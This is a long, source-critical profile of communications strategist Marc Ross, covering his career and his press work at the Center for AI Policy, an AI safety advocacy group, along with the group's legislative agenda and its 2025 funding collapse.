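# Marc Ross: Career and Work as Communications Director of the Center for AI Policy

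## Ross's career in campaigns, trade and corporate communications

Marc A. Ross is a communications strategist in Washington, DC. He worked on Republican presidential campaigns, for a US-China trade association and on corporate public affairs, and founded the consultancy Caracal. He was also communications director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small advocacy group that urged Congress to pass binding AI safety law and closed in 2025.

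A communications strategist in Washington manages what reporters, voters and lawmakers hear about a client. The work is part of public affairs, the business of influencing policymakers and public debate on behalf of companies, associations or causes. A strategist writes the client's argument, trains the person who will make it and finds somewhere for it to appear, while a lobbyist meets with legislators and their aides. Ross claims experience in most of the job's daily tasks in *Marc Ross*, his profile on SpeakerHub, a directory where speakers advertise themselves: drafting talking points and press releases, preparing people for government testimony, coaching executives for interviews, writing economic white papers, and ghostwriting opinion articles for clients. He has also been a spokesman.

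Much of this effort goes into earned media, which is coverage that journalists choose to give an organisation rather than advertising it pays for. Jason Green-Lowe, CAIP's executive director, explained in a May 2025 fundraising appeal that news outlets "quote us because they see us as relevant to their story". He wrote that lobbying groups want such coverage because congressional aides who have read about a group in the news take its proposals more seriously and more readily agree to a meeting.

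CAIP was a 501(c)(4) organisation, a type of US nonprofit named after a section of the tax code. These groups may lobby and endorse candidates, but their donors cannot deduct gifts from their taxes. The more familiar 501(c)(3) charities can offer donors the deduction, but they face limits on lobbying and may not endorse candidates. A communications director at a 501(c)(4) can therefore use press statements to urge Congress to pass a particular bill.

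### Four biographies

Four short biographies cover Ross's life before CAIP, and none is independent of him or his employer. The shortest is the Center for AI Policy's *Marc Ross*, a two-sentence entry on the group's website. Green-Lowe wrote a fuller one for his appeal, to present the team to donors as experienced. The other two, the SpeakerHub profile and eSpeakers' *Marc Ross*, come from speakers' directories.

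| Biography | Experience | Campaigns | Company, trade and policy work | Teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy | 25 years running national media and political campaigns | Several Republican presidential campaigns | None named | Adjunct professor of globalization, George Washington University |
| Green-Lowe | Over 30 years in communications | John McCain, 2008 | Microsoft's antitrust defence, 2000; US-China Business Council | Professor of American politics, George Washington University |
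| SpeakerHub | No figure | National campaigns in the US and UK, none named | Technology antitrust, US-China commerce, NATO's 50th anniversary summit | None |
| eSpeakers | No figure | Campaigns in the US and UK, none named | Technology antitrust, international trade, energy policy | Lecturer on campaign strategy at the Leadership Institute |

CAIP and Green-Lowe gave different figures for Ross's years of experience, but they were counting different things. CAIP counted 25 years of running national campaigns, which implies a start in about 1999, since Ross was at CAIP by May 2024. Green-Lowe's figure, from May 2025, covers communications work of any kind and implies a start in 1995 or earlier. Both figures would fit if Ross entered communications in the early or middle 1990s and took on national campaigns at the end of the decade. This is only a possibility, because neither biography includes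 a start year or a first employer. The earliest item in the profiles with a known date is the NATO summit held in Washington in April 1999, which Ross lists among the policy issues he has worked on, without a job title.

CAIP and Green-Lowe agree that Ross taught at George Washington University, but the details of his post are harder to settle. An adjunct is a part-time teacher whom a university usually hires course by course, and adjuncts often teach more than one subject. Ross claims both globalization and American politics among his areas of expertise on SpeakerHub, so he may have taught both. CAIP's wording looks closer to a formal job title because it includes the rank, which Green-Lowe leaves out, but neither biography gives a year, department or course name. Neither cites a university record, which would decide the matter.

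The post is missing from both speaker profiles, which is odd because speakers normally advertise university appointments. Ross's eSpeakers profile lists talks at the business schools of the University of North Carolina and the University of Southern California, and lectures for the Leadership Institute, which trains conservative activists. That profile has no mention of Caracal or China, so it probably predates both, and the university teaching may have come later.

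### Microsoft, the MBA and the McCain campaign

According to his own pages, Ross was born in Michigan and earned a Bachelor of Liberal Studies from Bowling Green State University in Ohio. His work for Microsoft is the earliest job that any source dates.

Green-Lowe says Ross had a role in advising Microsoft's defence in 2000. The US Justice Department and a group of states had sued the company in 1998 for using its Windows monopoly to shut out competitors. In 2000 a federal judge ruled against Microsoft and ordered its break-up, but an appeals court threw out the order the following year. None of the other biographers names Microsoft. Ross's own profiles list "technology antitrust" among his issues, which is consistent with Green-Lowe's claim but could describe other work. It is unknown whether Ross worked for Microsoft directly, for an agency or for an allied group.

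Microsoft fought the case in public as well as in court, which gave communications people plenty to do. The American Prospect's *Mr Gates Goes Washington* describes two of the organisations it used. One was a self-described grassroots network of citizens and businesses with a stake in Microsoft's success. Its website called it non-partisan, but when the magazine's reporter questioned its independence, a Microsoft press representative conceded that it was really just a website run by the company. The other, the Association for Competitive Technology, presented itself as an independent coalition of technology firms. Its website listed eight members, including Microsoft and a company Microsoft owned, and it spent nearly all its resources on fighting the antitrust case. The reporter called it in effect a front group. Green-Lowe places Ross in the case at the time of this campaign, but nothing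 connects him to either organisation.

Ross studied for an MBA at the University of North Carolina's Kenan-Flagler Business School from 2006 to 2008. The dates are from his SpeakerHub profile. His eSpeakers profile lists the programme as OneMBA, with an emphasis on global business and international relations. Both accounts are Ross's own, and they agree.

The degree overlapped with the only presidential campaign named in any of the biographies, Republican John McCain's 2008 run against Barack Obama, which McCain lost. Green-Lowe writes that Ross had "roles advising the McCain campaign", which could mean anything from daily work at headquarters to occasional advice. He does not give Ross's title or say which part of the campaign Ross advised.

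CAIP mentions several Republican presidential campaigns, which must include at least one more, but it is unclear which. In the two speaker profiles, Ross writes of campaigns "for the highest offices in the United States and the United Kingdom" without naming a party or candidate. He is the only source for the British work. His Republican background is described by CAIP and Green-Lowe, and it was useful for CAIP to include on its staff page because the group was trying to win over a Republican Congress.

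### The US-China Business Council

Ross's job at the US-China Business Council is the best documented on the list, because the council printed his name and title while he worked there. The council, founded in 1973, is a nonprofit association of American companies that do business with China. Its magazine carried articles on topics such as protecting trade secrets from Chinese competitors and getting approval to invest in restricted industries.

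The China Business Review (2012) lists Marc A. Ross as communications and publications director on the masthead of all four quarterly issues that year, and the first issue of the China Business Review (2013) lists him with the same title. He therefore held the post for at least about a year. Neither Green-Lowe nor Ross's profiles give the dates he joined and left.

That issue was also the magazine's last in print. In a letter to readers, the editor, Christina Nelson, said that the council had considered printing and distribution costs and the changing media landscape, and would publish only online by April 2013. Subscribers would get a monthly email alert instead of a paper copy, and the website would no longer require a password. Ross's title suggests that the change fell within his department, but Nelson did not say whose idea it was.

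Unlike a campaign, a trade association speaks for many companies over years, and it needs the goodwill of officials whichever party is in office. Of the jobs on Ross's list, his trade association job most resembles his later post at CAIP, where he again ran communications for a Washington nonprofit concerned with federal policy.

### Caracal and Brigadoon

By the time he joined CAIP, Ross had two ventures of his own. One, Brigadoon, is a network of events for entrepreneurs and "thought leaders" (its site's term). It started in 2013, the year of the last masthead that lists him. According to its site, it grew out of frustration at "spending too much time with the same people thinking the same way". The gatherings are discussions without slides, family-style dinners and excursions of several days, and Ross chooses the programme.

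Ross's consultancy is Caracal, whose legal entity, Caracal Strategies LLC, produces the Brigadoon events. He does not give the firm's founding year in his profiles. On Brigadoon's *Caracal* page, he describes it as a "geopolitical business communications firm" for senior executives who handle public affairs, corporate affairs and communications, meaning that he advises companies on what to say, and to whom, when trade disputes, wars or elections affect their business. He names no clients there. Ross says Caracal puts into action the ideas that Brigadoon curates.

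The trade magazine PRWeek had Ross as a guest on its podcast in *Marc Ross, Caracal* (2022), an episode from the week after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. He and two of the magazine's editors discussed President Biden's first State of the Union address and the use of social media by Ukrainian officials and Russian propagandists. PRWeek introduced Brigadoon as a news and information platform, which does not match the dinners and excursions on Brigadoon's own site, though the name may have covered both.

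Other people are called Marc Ross, but two sources indicate that the consultant and the CAIP official are the same person. The notes for *Marc A. Ross*, an episode of Fat Tony's Podcast, describe the guest as founder of Caracal and Brigadoon and communications director at CAIP. Green-Lowe's biography connects CAIP's communications director to the US-China Business Council, whose masthead lists a Marc Ross with the same middle initial.

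Ross kept the consultancy open when he took the CAIP post. In the summer of 2024, Caracal was selling places on a course of ten 45-minute lectures about the politics that international companies have to deal with, scheduled from 9 July to 10 September (Caracal, 2024).

### How Ross thinks about communication

Ross discussed communication strategy in a podcast interview with Christian Hunt, a writer on behavioural science and compliance. According to Hunt's summary of the episode, Human Risk Podcast's *Marc Ross on Communication Strategy* (2023), Ross argues that great ideas are no use to a politician who cannot get elected to carry them out. The two also discussed how corporate leaders communicate differently from politicians, and why a strategist's skill sometimes lies in keeping things out of the news.

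Those points are consistent because candidates and companies need different things. A candidate whom voters have never heard of will lose, so publicity is worth some risk. A company can sell its products for years without appearing in a political story, and such a story may attract regulators or campaigners. Staying out of the news can therefore be the better result for the company, although it leaves the strategist with no press coverage to show for the work.

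Ross thinks companies have less and less choice about this, though he has a commercial interest in that view because he sells campaign skills to chief executives. In the announcement for his 2024 course, he wrote that the old ideal of answering only to shareholders "is gone", and that executives now face governments, journalists, bloggers, campaign groups, employees and voters who all want a say in the business. If he is right, a chief executive has to win over the public much as a candidate does.

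Ross repeatedly describes his method as "high-low" communication, by which he means being at ease with both elite and popular audiences. His examples are reading the *Financial Times* and *Vanity Fair* equally, and speaking both in London boardrooms and with union activists in Detroit.

Ross does not define "high-frequency" communication, but his use of the term on SpeakerHub makes it fairly clear that he means a steady stream of output through many channels at once. He names the web, email, audio, video, social media, paid advertising, magazines, press conferences and events. His own newsletter, Caracal's *Geopolitics @ Dawn*, is an example. In the 13 November 2024 edition, a week after Donald Trump's election victory, he briefly covered press reports on Japanese carmakers' lobbying, South Korean golf diplomacy and the climate summit in Baku, and told companies to prepare for changes in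 trade policy. He then advised readers to have a specialist in geopolitical communications on their team, added that Caracal was there to help, and linked in a postscript to that day's edition of another Caracal bulletin. The method relies on reaching readers often enough that they think of the sender when a problem arises, so no single item has to be long or original.

Ross spoke with Hunt a second time, from a Brigadoon gathering in Sundance, Utah, about a hobby. He orders Negronis wherever he travels and photographs them, including the bad ones from airport lounges, for a magazine-style project called *50 Negronis*. According to the summary of Human Risk's *Marc Ross on The Art of The Negroni* (2026), he argues that communicators, business leaders and even politicians should try similar creative experiments and let some of their personality show, because people respond to what feels genuine.

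## Joining the Center for AI Policy and running its press work

CAIP was less than a year old when Ross joined. Four volunteers launched it in June 2023, none of whom had political experience, according to Green-Lowe. They made their first few professional hires that winter, and soon afterwards much of the founding team left for other projects. Green-Lowe arrived as legislative director and ended up running the organisation while still drafting its bill. CAIP had five or fewer full-time employees for most of its first year and reached its full size of ten only in January 2025.

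### What CAIP wanted from Congress

CAIP wanted laws that would make companies less likely to build or release extremely dangerous AI. Green-Lowe named three dangers: bioweapons, an "intelligence explosion" (AI rapidly making itself more capable) and gradual disempowerment, in which people lose control of society as machines take over their roles. He thought most AI models added little to these risks, so CAIP's proposals covered only the most advanced general-purpose systems and the chips they run on.

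The group concentrated on Congress because its decisions last. A new president can cancel the previous one's executive orders, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI, and the federal government can override state laws, but Congress very rarely repeals its own laws. Congress is also slow, so Green-Lowe did not expect to pass a bill in any particular year. He wanted congressional staff to know CAIP's plan well enough to use it when a disaster or a mass movement pushed them to act. In his view, the AI safety movement had already wasted one such opportunity in spring 2023 because it had no concrete policy to offer.

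CAIP proposed the Responsible AI Act, a complete draft bill for lawmakers to adopt or adapt. It would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to undergo private audits. A small new government office would judge whether each audit was accurate and complete, and could block a system's release if the audit fell short. Some developers already hire outside evaluators, but they do so voluntarily and can restrict what the evaluators see. Green-Lowe expected a legal requirement to give auditors more leverage, since companies could no longer do without them.

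The draft would also let groups of people sue over an AI disaster that caused at least $1 billion in tangible damage. The largest data centres would have to meet security standards and check who their customers were. The government would get limited emergency powers to stop a system that was causing a catastrophe or escaping human control. CAIP published the first edition in April 2024 and a second a year later, which relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy so that Republicans would find it easier to support.

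CAIP did not ask for a ban or a pause on AI development. Green-Lowe wrote that congressional staff responded with "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting" when advocates raised a ban on superintelligence research, but invited them back when they discussed mandatory audits. He conceded that a global moratorium would probably protect people better if governments could enact and enforce it.

CAIP's agenda made it hard to find staff. Green-Lowe argued that people with a record of concern about AI safety tend to be philosophers and computer scientists, few of whom have the skills to operate on Capitol Hill. CAIP therefore hired both AI safety people and Washington professionals. The AI safety people learned advocacy from their colleagues and taught them why AI might be dangerous and how to explain it. The communications team had the same mix. Ross came from campaigns and trade associations,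 Jakub Kraus had a data science degree and had done research for the Center for AI Safety, a separate nonprofit, and Ivan Torres was a community organiser. None of Ross's biographies mentions any work on AI before CAIP, so he presumably had to learn the subject on the job.

### When Ross joined

Ross was communications director by 12 March 2024, when Fat Tony's Podcast released an interview with him and listed that title in its notes. He probably joined between about December 2023 and that date, since CAIP made its first professional hires in the winter of 2023. CAIP's list of press releases has no announcement of his appointment.

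The group's output hints at a narrower range of start dates. Center for AI Policy's *Press Release* page has a single entry from 2023, dated 14 December. The next is from 22 February 2024, and seven more appeared by the end of April. Center for AI Policy's *Opinion* page has one article from September 2023 and no others until 15 February 2024, after which new pieces appeared regularly. The first of these was Center for AI Policy's *Three Questions for the Munich Security Conference* (2024), published the day before the conference opened. A communications director who started in January or February would explain the change of pace, but so would other professional staff arriving at about the same time.

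Ross spoke with host Sebastian Lees for 58 minutes on Fat Tony's Podcast. According to the podcast, they discussed "the importance of geopolitical communications and AI policy", but the published notes include none of Ross's arguments about AI.

Ross kept running his consultancy, Caracal, throughout his time at CAIP. Caracal's November 2024 newsletter is signed "Marc", and another of the firm's bulletins, *AI @ Noon*, was still appearing on 24 April 2025, shortly before he left CAIP. No source gives his working hours at either organisation.

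That April edition is the closest Ross's own business came to commenting on AI policy during his time at CAIP, and it is unflattering to his employer. It says that the Trump administration had adopted a "build fast, worry later" approach and that organisations like CAIP "struggle to gain political traction". The item is unsigned, and because the bulletin is a digest of the day's news, the judgement may have come from an article that Ross or a colleague was summarising. The edition did not disclose that Caracal's founder worked for CAIP.

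### Statements, memos and a billboard

CAIP's press operation depended on speed, so the group tried to publish a quotable reaction on the same day as any event reporters were bound to cover. Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* came out in July 2024, on the day the *Washington Post* ran the article by OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman. Green-Lowe agreed with Altman about cybersecurity and export controls but called them insufficient. When Trump named the technology entrepreneur David Sacks as his "AI and crypto czar" on 5 December, the Center for AI Policy (2024) issued a statement the same day, calling Sacks "experienced and thoughtful" and saying it looked forward to working with him.

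Each of these statements opens with the event, gives Green-Lowe's name and title, and continues with several paragraphs of quotation, so a journalist on deadline can copy a sentence or two without calling anyone. Some of the events were only loosely connected to AI law. CAIP issued a release when a researcher who worried about AI won a Nobel Prize, and published commentary on the Super Bowl advertisements and horror films.

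For scheduled events, CAIP also wrote a memo beforehand. The Center for AI Policy's *Memo* (2024) of 5 March predicted that President Biden would repeat the points of his executive order in the State of the Union address, and said CAIP would watch whether he pressed Congress to act. Two days after the memo, CAIP released a statement on the speech.

The group did the same for the presidential debates. In the Center for AI Policy's *Memo* (2024) of 25 June, two days before Biden debated Trump, it collected remarks in which each man had called AI frightening or staggering, and asked what either planned to do about it. The choice was shrewd for a group that needed both parties, because the remarks presented fear of AI as something the candidates shared. The moderators did not ask about AI. That night, in the Center for AI Policy's *AI Concerns Absent From the Presidential Debate* (2024), Green-Lowe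 called the omission "a significant oversight" and cited a YouGov survey in which nearly half of Americans were concerned about superintelligent machines.

CAIP tried again in September, before the debate between Trump and Kamala Harris. The Center for AI Policy's *Memo* (2024) suggested three questions for the moderators and predicted that they would ask at least one about AI. CAIP's release that night was headlined "Presidential Candidates Disappointingly Quiet on AI". If the memos were meant to get AI safety onto the debate stage, they did not succeed, though each disappointment gave CAIP a reason to issue another statement.

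CAIP also paid for publicity, sponsoring a mobile video billboard during the Democratic National Convention in August 2024 with a 15-second advertisement: "Sam Altman is not Uncle Sam. Don't put him in charge of AI safety." CAIP explained in *Democratizing AI Governance* (2024) that Altman was a symbol of power concentrated in too few hands and was filling a gap left by Congress. It pointed out that he had called for a licensing agency for powerful AI while OpenAI's lobbyists worked to weaken the European Union's AI Act.

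Six weeks later, CAIP gave a different explanation in *Sam Altman's Dangerous and Unquenchable Craving for Power* (2024), saying the billboard was there to remind people that Altman had not replaced the safety engineers who quit OpenAI. The two explanations are compatible, but a delegate who saw only the slogan would have understood the first and could hardly have guessed the second. By October the billboard had become part of a series of attacks on Altman that CAIP had kept up since May. Campaigns often use one famous person to represent a whole industry, and Ross had worked on campaigns, but no source says whose idea this was.

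That problem of credit affects nearly all of CAIP's output. Ross held the job that would normally produce it, but in December 2024 his staff page on the Center for AI Policy website listed only one item under his name. Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Commends the Release of the Bipartisan AI Task Force's Landmark Report* (2024) was issued on 17 December, when a House task force published its findings, and the speaker in it is Green-Lowe. The release also appears on Center for AI Policy's *Jason Green-Lowe* page, along with the debate memos, the October attack on Altman and most of the other statements.

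The listing does not show who wrote them. Press officers routinely draft their bosses' statements, and Ross's SpeakerHub profile lists press releases and ghostwritten opinion articles among his past work. He may have written many of CAIP's statements, edited them, or mainly sent them to reporters. Green-Lowe says Kraus founded and maintained the weekly newsletter and the podcast. The contribution he credits to Ross by name is "the culture he built of fearless, friendly engagement with the press".

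### From a press release to *Fortune*

One statement from February 2025 can be traced from the event that prompted it to the news story. The AI Safety Institute, a small body within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), developed safety guidelines and tested new AI models. On 19 February, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was about to dismiss its probationary employees, generally those in their first year. The institute was so new that this meant most of its staff.

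CAIP responded that day with *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025). In it, Green-Lowe wrote that about 500 jobs were threatened and argued that the cuts would remove the experts who could tell when AI was likely to create nuclear or biological risks. He left open whether cutting probationary staff made sense in other departments, but he asked Elon Musk's cost-cutting team to keep the AI experts, quoting Musk's recent wish to make OpenAI a "safety-focused force for good" again. He also urged Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, to protect the experts' work.

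*Fortune* published its story, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025), at 12:53 the next afternoon. It quoted Green-Lowe several times, and every quoted word is in the release, so Meyer would not have needed to interview him. One passage closed with Green-Lowe's most polished line, which contrasted efficiency with "thoughtlessly crippling the only office protecting us against catastrophe". Neither the release nor the article names Ross.

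This was a success by press-office standards, because a group of ten people got its argument, in its own words, into a national business magazine within about a day. But Meyer also quoted Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology and Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, and he used Carson's phrase "a gift to China" as a subheading. Even without CAIP, the story would have run and included critics of the cuts.

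Green-Lowe had written partly to persuade the administration, offering it a way to make an exception without admitting a mistake. Meyer reported Green-Lowe's call for Lutnick to learn about the department's work and explain how he would protect it, but left out the appeal to Musk and the request for exceptions, as journalists are free to do with earned media.

### Did the press work succeed?

In his May 2025 appeal, Green-Lowe counted 46 pieces of earned media, alongside 406 meetings with congressional offices and 122 blog posts. He also claimed that CAIP had shifted coverage of AI safety "from suspicion and doubt to earnest support". He wrote that reporters had once treated the movement as a naive or corrupt project of self-interested billionaires and taken an unhealthy interest in who funded it, but now discussed its proposals and cast its advocates as heroes. He attributed the change to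 steadily building relationships with journalists, which included supplying facts and introductions for stories that never quoted CAIP.

The number is plausible but hard to check, because Green-Lowe did not publish the full list. Forty-six pieces in just under two years is about two a month, a respectable rate for so small a group. CAIP's website has a sample of nine, including pieces from the *New York Times*, Politico, Fox News and a local television station in Louisiana. Another of the nine, from DC Journal, has a headline that reads like an opinion article's ("To prevent an AI catastrophe, Biden's EO needs teeth"), and an article a group writes itself is a weaker sign of interest from reporters than a news story that quotes it. The total also covers CAIP's whole existence, so some of the 46 may date from before Ross arrived.

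There is much less evidence for the claim about tone. Green-Lowe made it while asking for money, and he offered no articles from before and after for comparison. After CAIP closed, a former colleague of Ross's gave other organisations some of the credit but otherwise repeated the claim in nearly the same words, so this hardly counts as a second observation. The colleague also wrote that CAIP's overall impact was not known.

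The old suspicion seems to have lingered. In July 2024, after Ross had joined, CAIP complained to *Reason* magazine about a "deeply misleading" critique of its model legislation. Replying to Green-Lowe's appeal, a reader who worked in government relations said that coverage, including Politico's, tying AI safety groups to their funders might have scared donors away.

Even if coverage did grow friendlier, CAIP was one of many possible causes. It organised a letter to Congress in November 2024, but Center for AI Policy's *Coalition Urges Congress to Pass Responsible AI Legislation Before Year End* (2024) lists twelve signatories, so eleven other organisations could also claim the letter as their work. Hollywood actors had also brought publicity to the fight over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. The change of government mattered too, because once the Trump administration began cutting a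 safety agency, reporters needed people to criticise the cuts, and AI safety groups were the obvious ones to call. The Hill covered the same layoffs the following week in a story that CAIP lists as its own coverage, but that story was again about the administration's conduct.

The day after CAIP's statement on the layoffs, Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) described a Republican Party that had once been willing to discuss safety but now cared mainly about innovation, national security and competition. Vice President JD Vance had just said in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. Green-Lowe was writing about journalists, not the White House, so this does not refute him. But it makes the press coverage weaker evidence of influence, because he wanted coverage chiefly as a way to reach Congress.

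A proper test of whether CAIP's press work improved its coverage would start with a complete, dated list of the 46 pieces. Readers who did not know the dates could rate the tone of each piece, along with a sample of AI safety articles that did not mention CAIP and articles about similar groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation. If all three sets of articles became more favorable together, the cause was probably something they shared, such as the change of administration. The case for CAIP's press work would be much stronger if its coverage improved earlier or more than the rest. Emails between CAIP and reporters would also help show which stories began with a pitch and which would have run anyway.

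Measuring the effect on Congress would require different records, such as the group's calendar, which could show whether offices accepted more meetings after a prominent story. Green-Lowe already had some evidence that Congress took CAIP seriously. Three congressional offices printed CAIP's endorsement in their own press releases, and CAIP was the only organisation listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, an unsuccessful bill to help companies that sell synthetic DNA check their customers.

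Isolating Ross's contribution would be harder still, because there is little coverage from before he came or after he left to compare with coverage from his time there. CAIP had published almost nothing before early 2024, and it closed soon after he resigned.

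## Ross's resignation and the closure of the Center for AI Policy

Ross left CAIP in the first week of May 2025. On 7 May, Green-Lowe posted his fundraising appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site whose readers include donors to AI safety work. He wrote that Ross had left "earlier this month to write a book on globalization". Ross may have given notice some weeks earlier.

Ross appears to have given no public account of his departure, so the only explanation comes from his former boss, Green-Lowe. He gave the book as the reason and did not connect the resignation to CAIP's possible closure. CAIP was still operating, and Green-Lowe's budget left out raises and bonuses but included one new hire to replace Ross.

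It is unclear whether the shortage of money contributed to Ross's resignation. By the time Green-Lowe wrote the appeal, he was encouraging staff to look for other work, and a communications director would probably have known how bad the finances were. A fundraising letter is also an unlikely place to announce that a senior employee had lost confidence in the organisation, although Green-Lowe did not hide the problem from donors and told them that other staff were job-hunting. The book's subject also fits Ross's earlier career. He had taught globalization, and Brigadoon describes his consultancy, Caracal, as working "at the intersection of globalization, disruption, and politics". He could have wanted to write the book and also seen that his job might soon disappear.

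### CAIP runs out of money

CAIP needed at least $1.6 million a year, or about $133,000 a month, to keep its team of ten. It had about $150,000 in the bank. Without new donations, Green-Lowe expected to lay off the whole team at the end of May and spend what remained on unused leave, unexpected bills and an orderly shutdown.

CAIP spent nearly all of its budget on staff. About 3 percent went to events, 2 percent to office space and 2 percent to other administration, leaving roughly $149,000 per person for salaries and health insurance. Green-Lowe considered the salaries well below the market rate for experienced staff in Washington. CAIP had tried offering less in 2024, but he wrote that the candidates this attracted "tended to have serious and obvious problems".

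He saw no sensible way to make the organisation smaller. Two lobbyists already covered all 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees, and he thought they needed the support of policy experts, organisers and a communications director. When CAIP had gone without some of these roles, congressional offices asked which part of the public it represented and whom it had consulted about its bill, and it lost credibility when it had no good answer. He may well have been right about what lobbying requires, but it made CAIP hard to rescue, because a donor could not pay for a cheaper version of it.

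In 2024, several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. Green-Lowe estimated that recruiting an employee took 80 hours of work, while raising the money for a year of that person's salary took about one hour. He chose the size of his team on that basis, but in 2025 CAIP's funding fell by more than half. He listed eight funders who had turned the group down, including the Long-Term Future Fund, the blogger Scott Alexander and Open Philanthropy, a major backer of AI safety work.

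Green-Lowe had five other prospects, but most would pay too late. The Future of Life Institute would not announce its grant until June, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund would probably not pay until September or October. The Siegel Foundation had not yet agreed to accept an application. A private donor had pledged money to a sister charity that was still waiting for approval from the tax authorities. The fifth was an appeal on Manifund, a charity that raises money for projects online, where CAIP was competing with dozens of others. Even if all five had paid close to the most he expected, CAIP would barely have covered its costs for the year.

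The public appeal came late because CAIP had not thought it could raise much from the public. In a later comment, Green-Lowe called it "a last resort" and said he perhaps should have posted sooner. He also published the appeal on LessWrong, a related forum, as *Please Donate to CAIP (Post 1 of 7 on AI Governance)* (2025). One reader there reported giving $10,000 and another $30,000, which together would have paid for about nine days of operations. A third thought CAIP's relationships in Washington would be worth much more if it survived, and so was unwilling to give alone but would have joined a scheme that collected the money only if enough people pledged.

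Kraus announced in *AI Policy Weekly #77*, the last regular issue of CAIP's newsletter, that the group was "shuttering operations due to a lack of funding". He must have finished the issue on or after 28 May, because he cited quarterly figures that the chipmaker Nvidia published that day. He thought new donors might still revive CAIP, and he hoped to keep writing similar analyses in his own name.

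Kraus also listed what his colleagues had completed in their last normal week. Claudia Wilson had estimated what CAIP's model legislation would cost government and industry, and Joe Kwon had published an article urging AI companies to adopt shared evaluation methods. Kraus used most of the issue to review the newsletter's history, including eight bills that CAIP had endorsed and Congress had not passed. He did not mention Ross. The issue ended with the quotation "Incentives are superpowers; set them carefully" from Sam Altman, the target of CAIP's billboard the previous summer.

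The Center for AI Policy reports on its donations page that it ceased most active operations as of June 2025 and laid off most of its staff. It kept a small reserve for confidential reviews of important federal bills and for the Policy Advocacy Network, a grassroots project. To restart, it would need at least six months of funding at about $150,000 a month, or $900,000 in total.

The closure interrupted CAIP's work in Congress. The group had submitted fifteen proposals for adding AI safety measures to the annual defence and spending bills, and had planned to bring hundreds of volunteers to Washington that autumn. One employee spent part of the final weeks assembling CAIP's internal documents for anyone who wanted to start a successor.

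### Why the funders stopped giving

Green-Lowe blamed the funders' judgement. He wrote that CAIP's reputation among them had "quietly plummeted" and that nobody would tell him why. Some funders said they had more promising opportunities, some had lost faith in politics as a way to make AI safer, and some had heard from third parties that CAIP was not worth funding. Donors eventually told him that other groups were more cost-effective, but he said they "couldn't or wouldn't say which effects they thought were cheaper elsewhere". He said he would probably have accepted a specific criticism, such as evidence that CAIP had offended people or that its proposals were unrealistic.

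Green-Lowe made the wider case in *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of posts that began with the appeal. He argued that good policy ideas do not spread or become law by themselves, and that the AI safety movement pays too many people to think of ideas and too few to take them to lawmakers. In a comment, he wrote that a 200th study on the risks of AI can achieve little if there are only 60 advocates to use it.

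One major donor described to Green-Lowe a method of estimating how much good a group's laws would do and then asking how close they came to passing. Green-Lowe replied that CAIP's laws were less likely to pass than other groups' but would do much more good if they did. That defence works only if the extra good outweighs the lower chance of passing. A law that would do ten times as much good as another but is a hundred times less likely to pass is a worse bet. Green-Lowe had a better objection available: the method is unfair to a group preparing for a crisis, because CAIP's bill would look like a failure until the crisis came.

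Green-Lowe also thought funders had put far too much weight on the departure of Thomas Larsen, a co-founder who left in the spring of 2024. He said Larsen had lost interest "mostly for private reasons". But in his fuller account, Green-Lowe said that Larsen had found political change harder than expected, doubted that CAIP was powerful enough to succeed in the time left before superintelligence, and wanted to do more research and writing than the job allowed. A funder could reasonably ignore Larsen's wish to do more research and writing, but a founder's doubts about whether the organisation can succeed are relevant to a grant.

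A former colleague of Ross's, writing in September 2025, agreed that funders set the bar for advocacy too high. The colleague roughly estimated, largely from published grants, that less than 3 percent of AI safety money goes to direct advocacy. The share is low partly because the law limits charities' support for 501(c)(4) groups, and many foundations cannot fund them at all. CAIP ran into this problem on Manifund, whose representative promised that the charity could pass on CAIP's minimum target of $50,000 but was not sure it could handle the full $400,000 CAIP wanted.

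The colleague at first assumed that funders were broadly opposed to advocacy, but became less sure after talking to people familiar with the funding. Several of them attributed CAIP's difficulties mainly to its own mistakes. They said it had hired too quickly, leaving some employees in unsuitable jobs and the team short of skills such as technical expertise. A restructuring solved only part of the problem. The colleague added that CAIP had lacked a clear direction, and that disagreements over how to pursue its mission contributed to two founding team members leaving early.

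This explanation fits the timing better than a general dislike of advocacy, which would not explain why donors gave generously in 2024 and then stopped. It also fits with two funders' willingness to support at least some advocates. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had made several grants to CAIP, and Open Philanthropy had recommended a large one to Americans for Responsible Innovation, another group that lobbies on AI. The colleague also had no obvious reason to exaggerate CAIP's faults in an article calling for more money for similar groups.

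The evidence is still second-hand. The colleague did not identify the critics or give an example of a bad hire, so there are no grounds for applying the complaint to Ross or any other employee. In his appeal, Green-Lowe confirms only that he was hiring as fast as he could find suitable people. He considered the team modest and conservative for the money then available. He said feedback from staff had been "overwhelmingly positive", though he acknowledged that employees may flatter their boss.

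A sceptical reader of *Please Donate to CAIP (Post 1 of 7 on AI Governance)* had already suggested why funders might keep their criticisms private. Funders often know things that the public does not, but they gain little by publishing complaints about a group they have rejected, and their informants may want to remain anonymous. The reader argued that if funders had admired CAIP but found political grants awkward, they would have recommended it to donors with more freedom or said publicly that they had no serious objection. On this view, Green-Lowe's failure to get a specific criticism does not show that funders had none.

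That is a good reason for an outsider to hesitate before donating, but the eight funders who refused may not have reached their decisions independently. Some funders had relied on what third parties told them, and a few influential critics could have persuaded several of them. Green-Lowe listed Manifund among the funders who had declined, but Manifund's representative replied to the appeal that "we hadn't spoken with CAIP previously". CAIP may have approached someone who gives through the platform instead of Manifund's staff. The former colleague, however, knew of no funder that had dismissed CAIP without at least a brief evaluation.

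Other readers suspected motives that had little to do with CAIP's performance. One thought hostile press coverage might have scared donors away, but did not know whether it had affected any of CAIP's funders. That theory is hard to reconcile with Green-Lowe's claim that coverage of AI safety had become friendlier. If he was right, donors should have had less to fear in 2025 than before.

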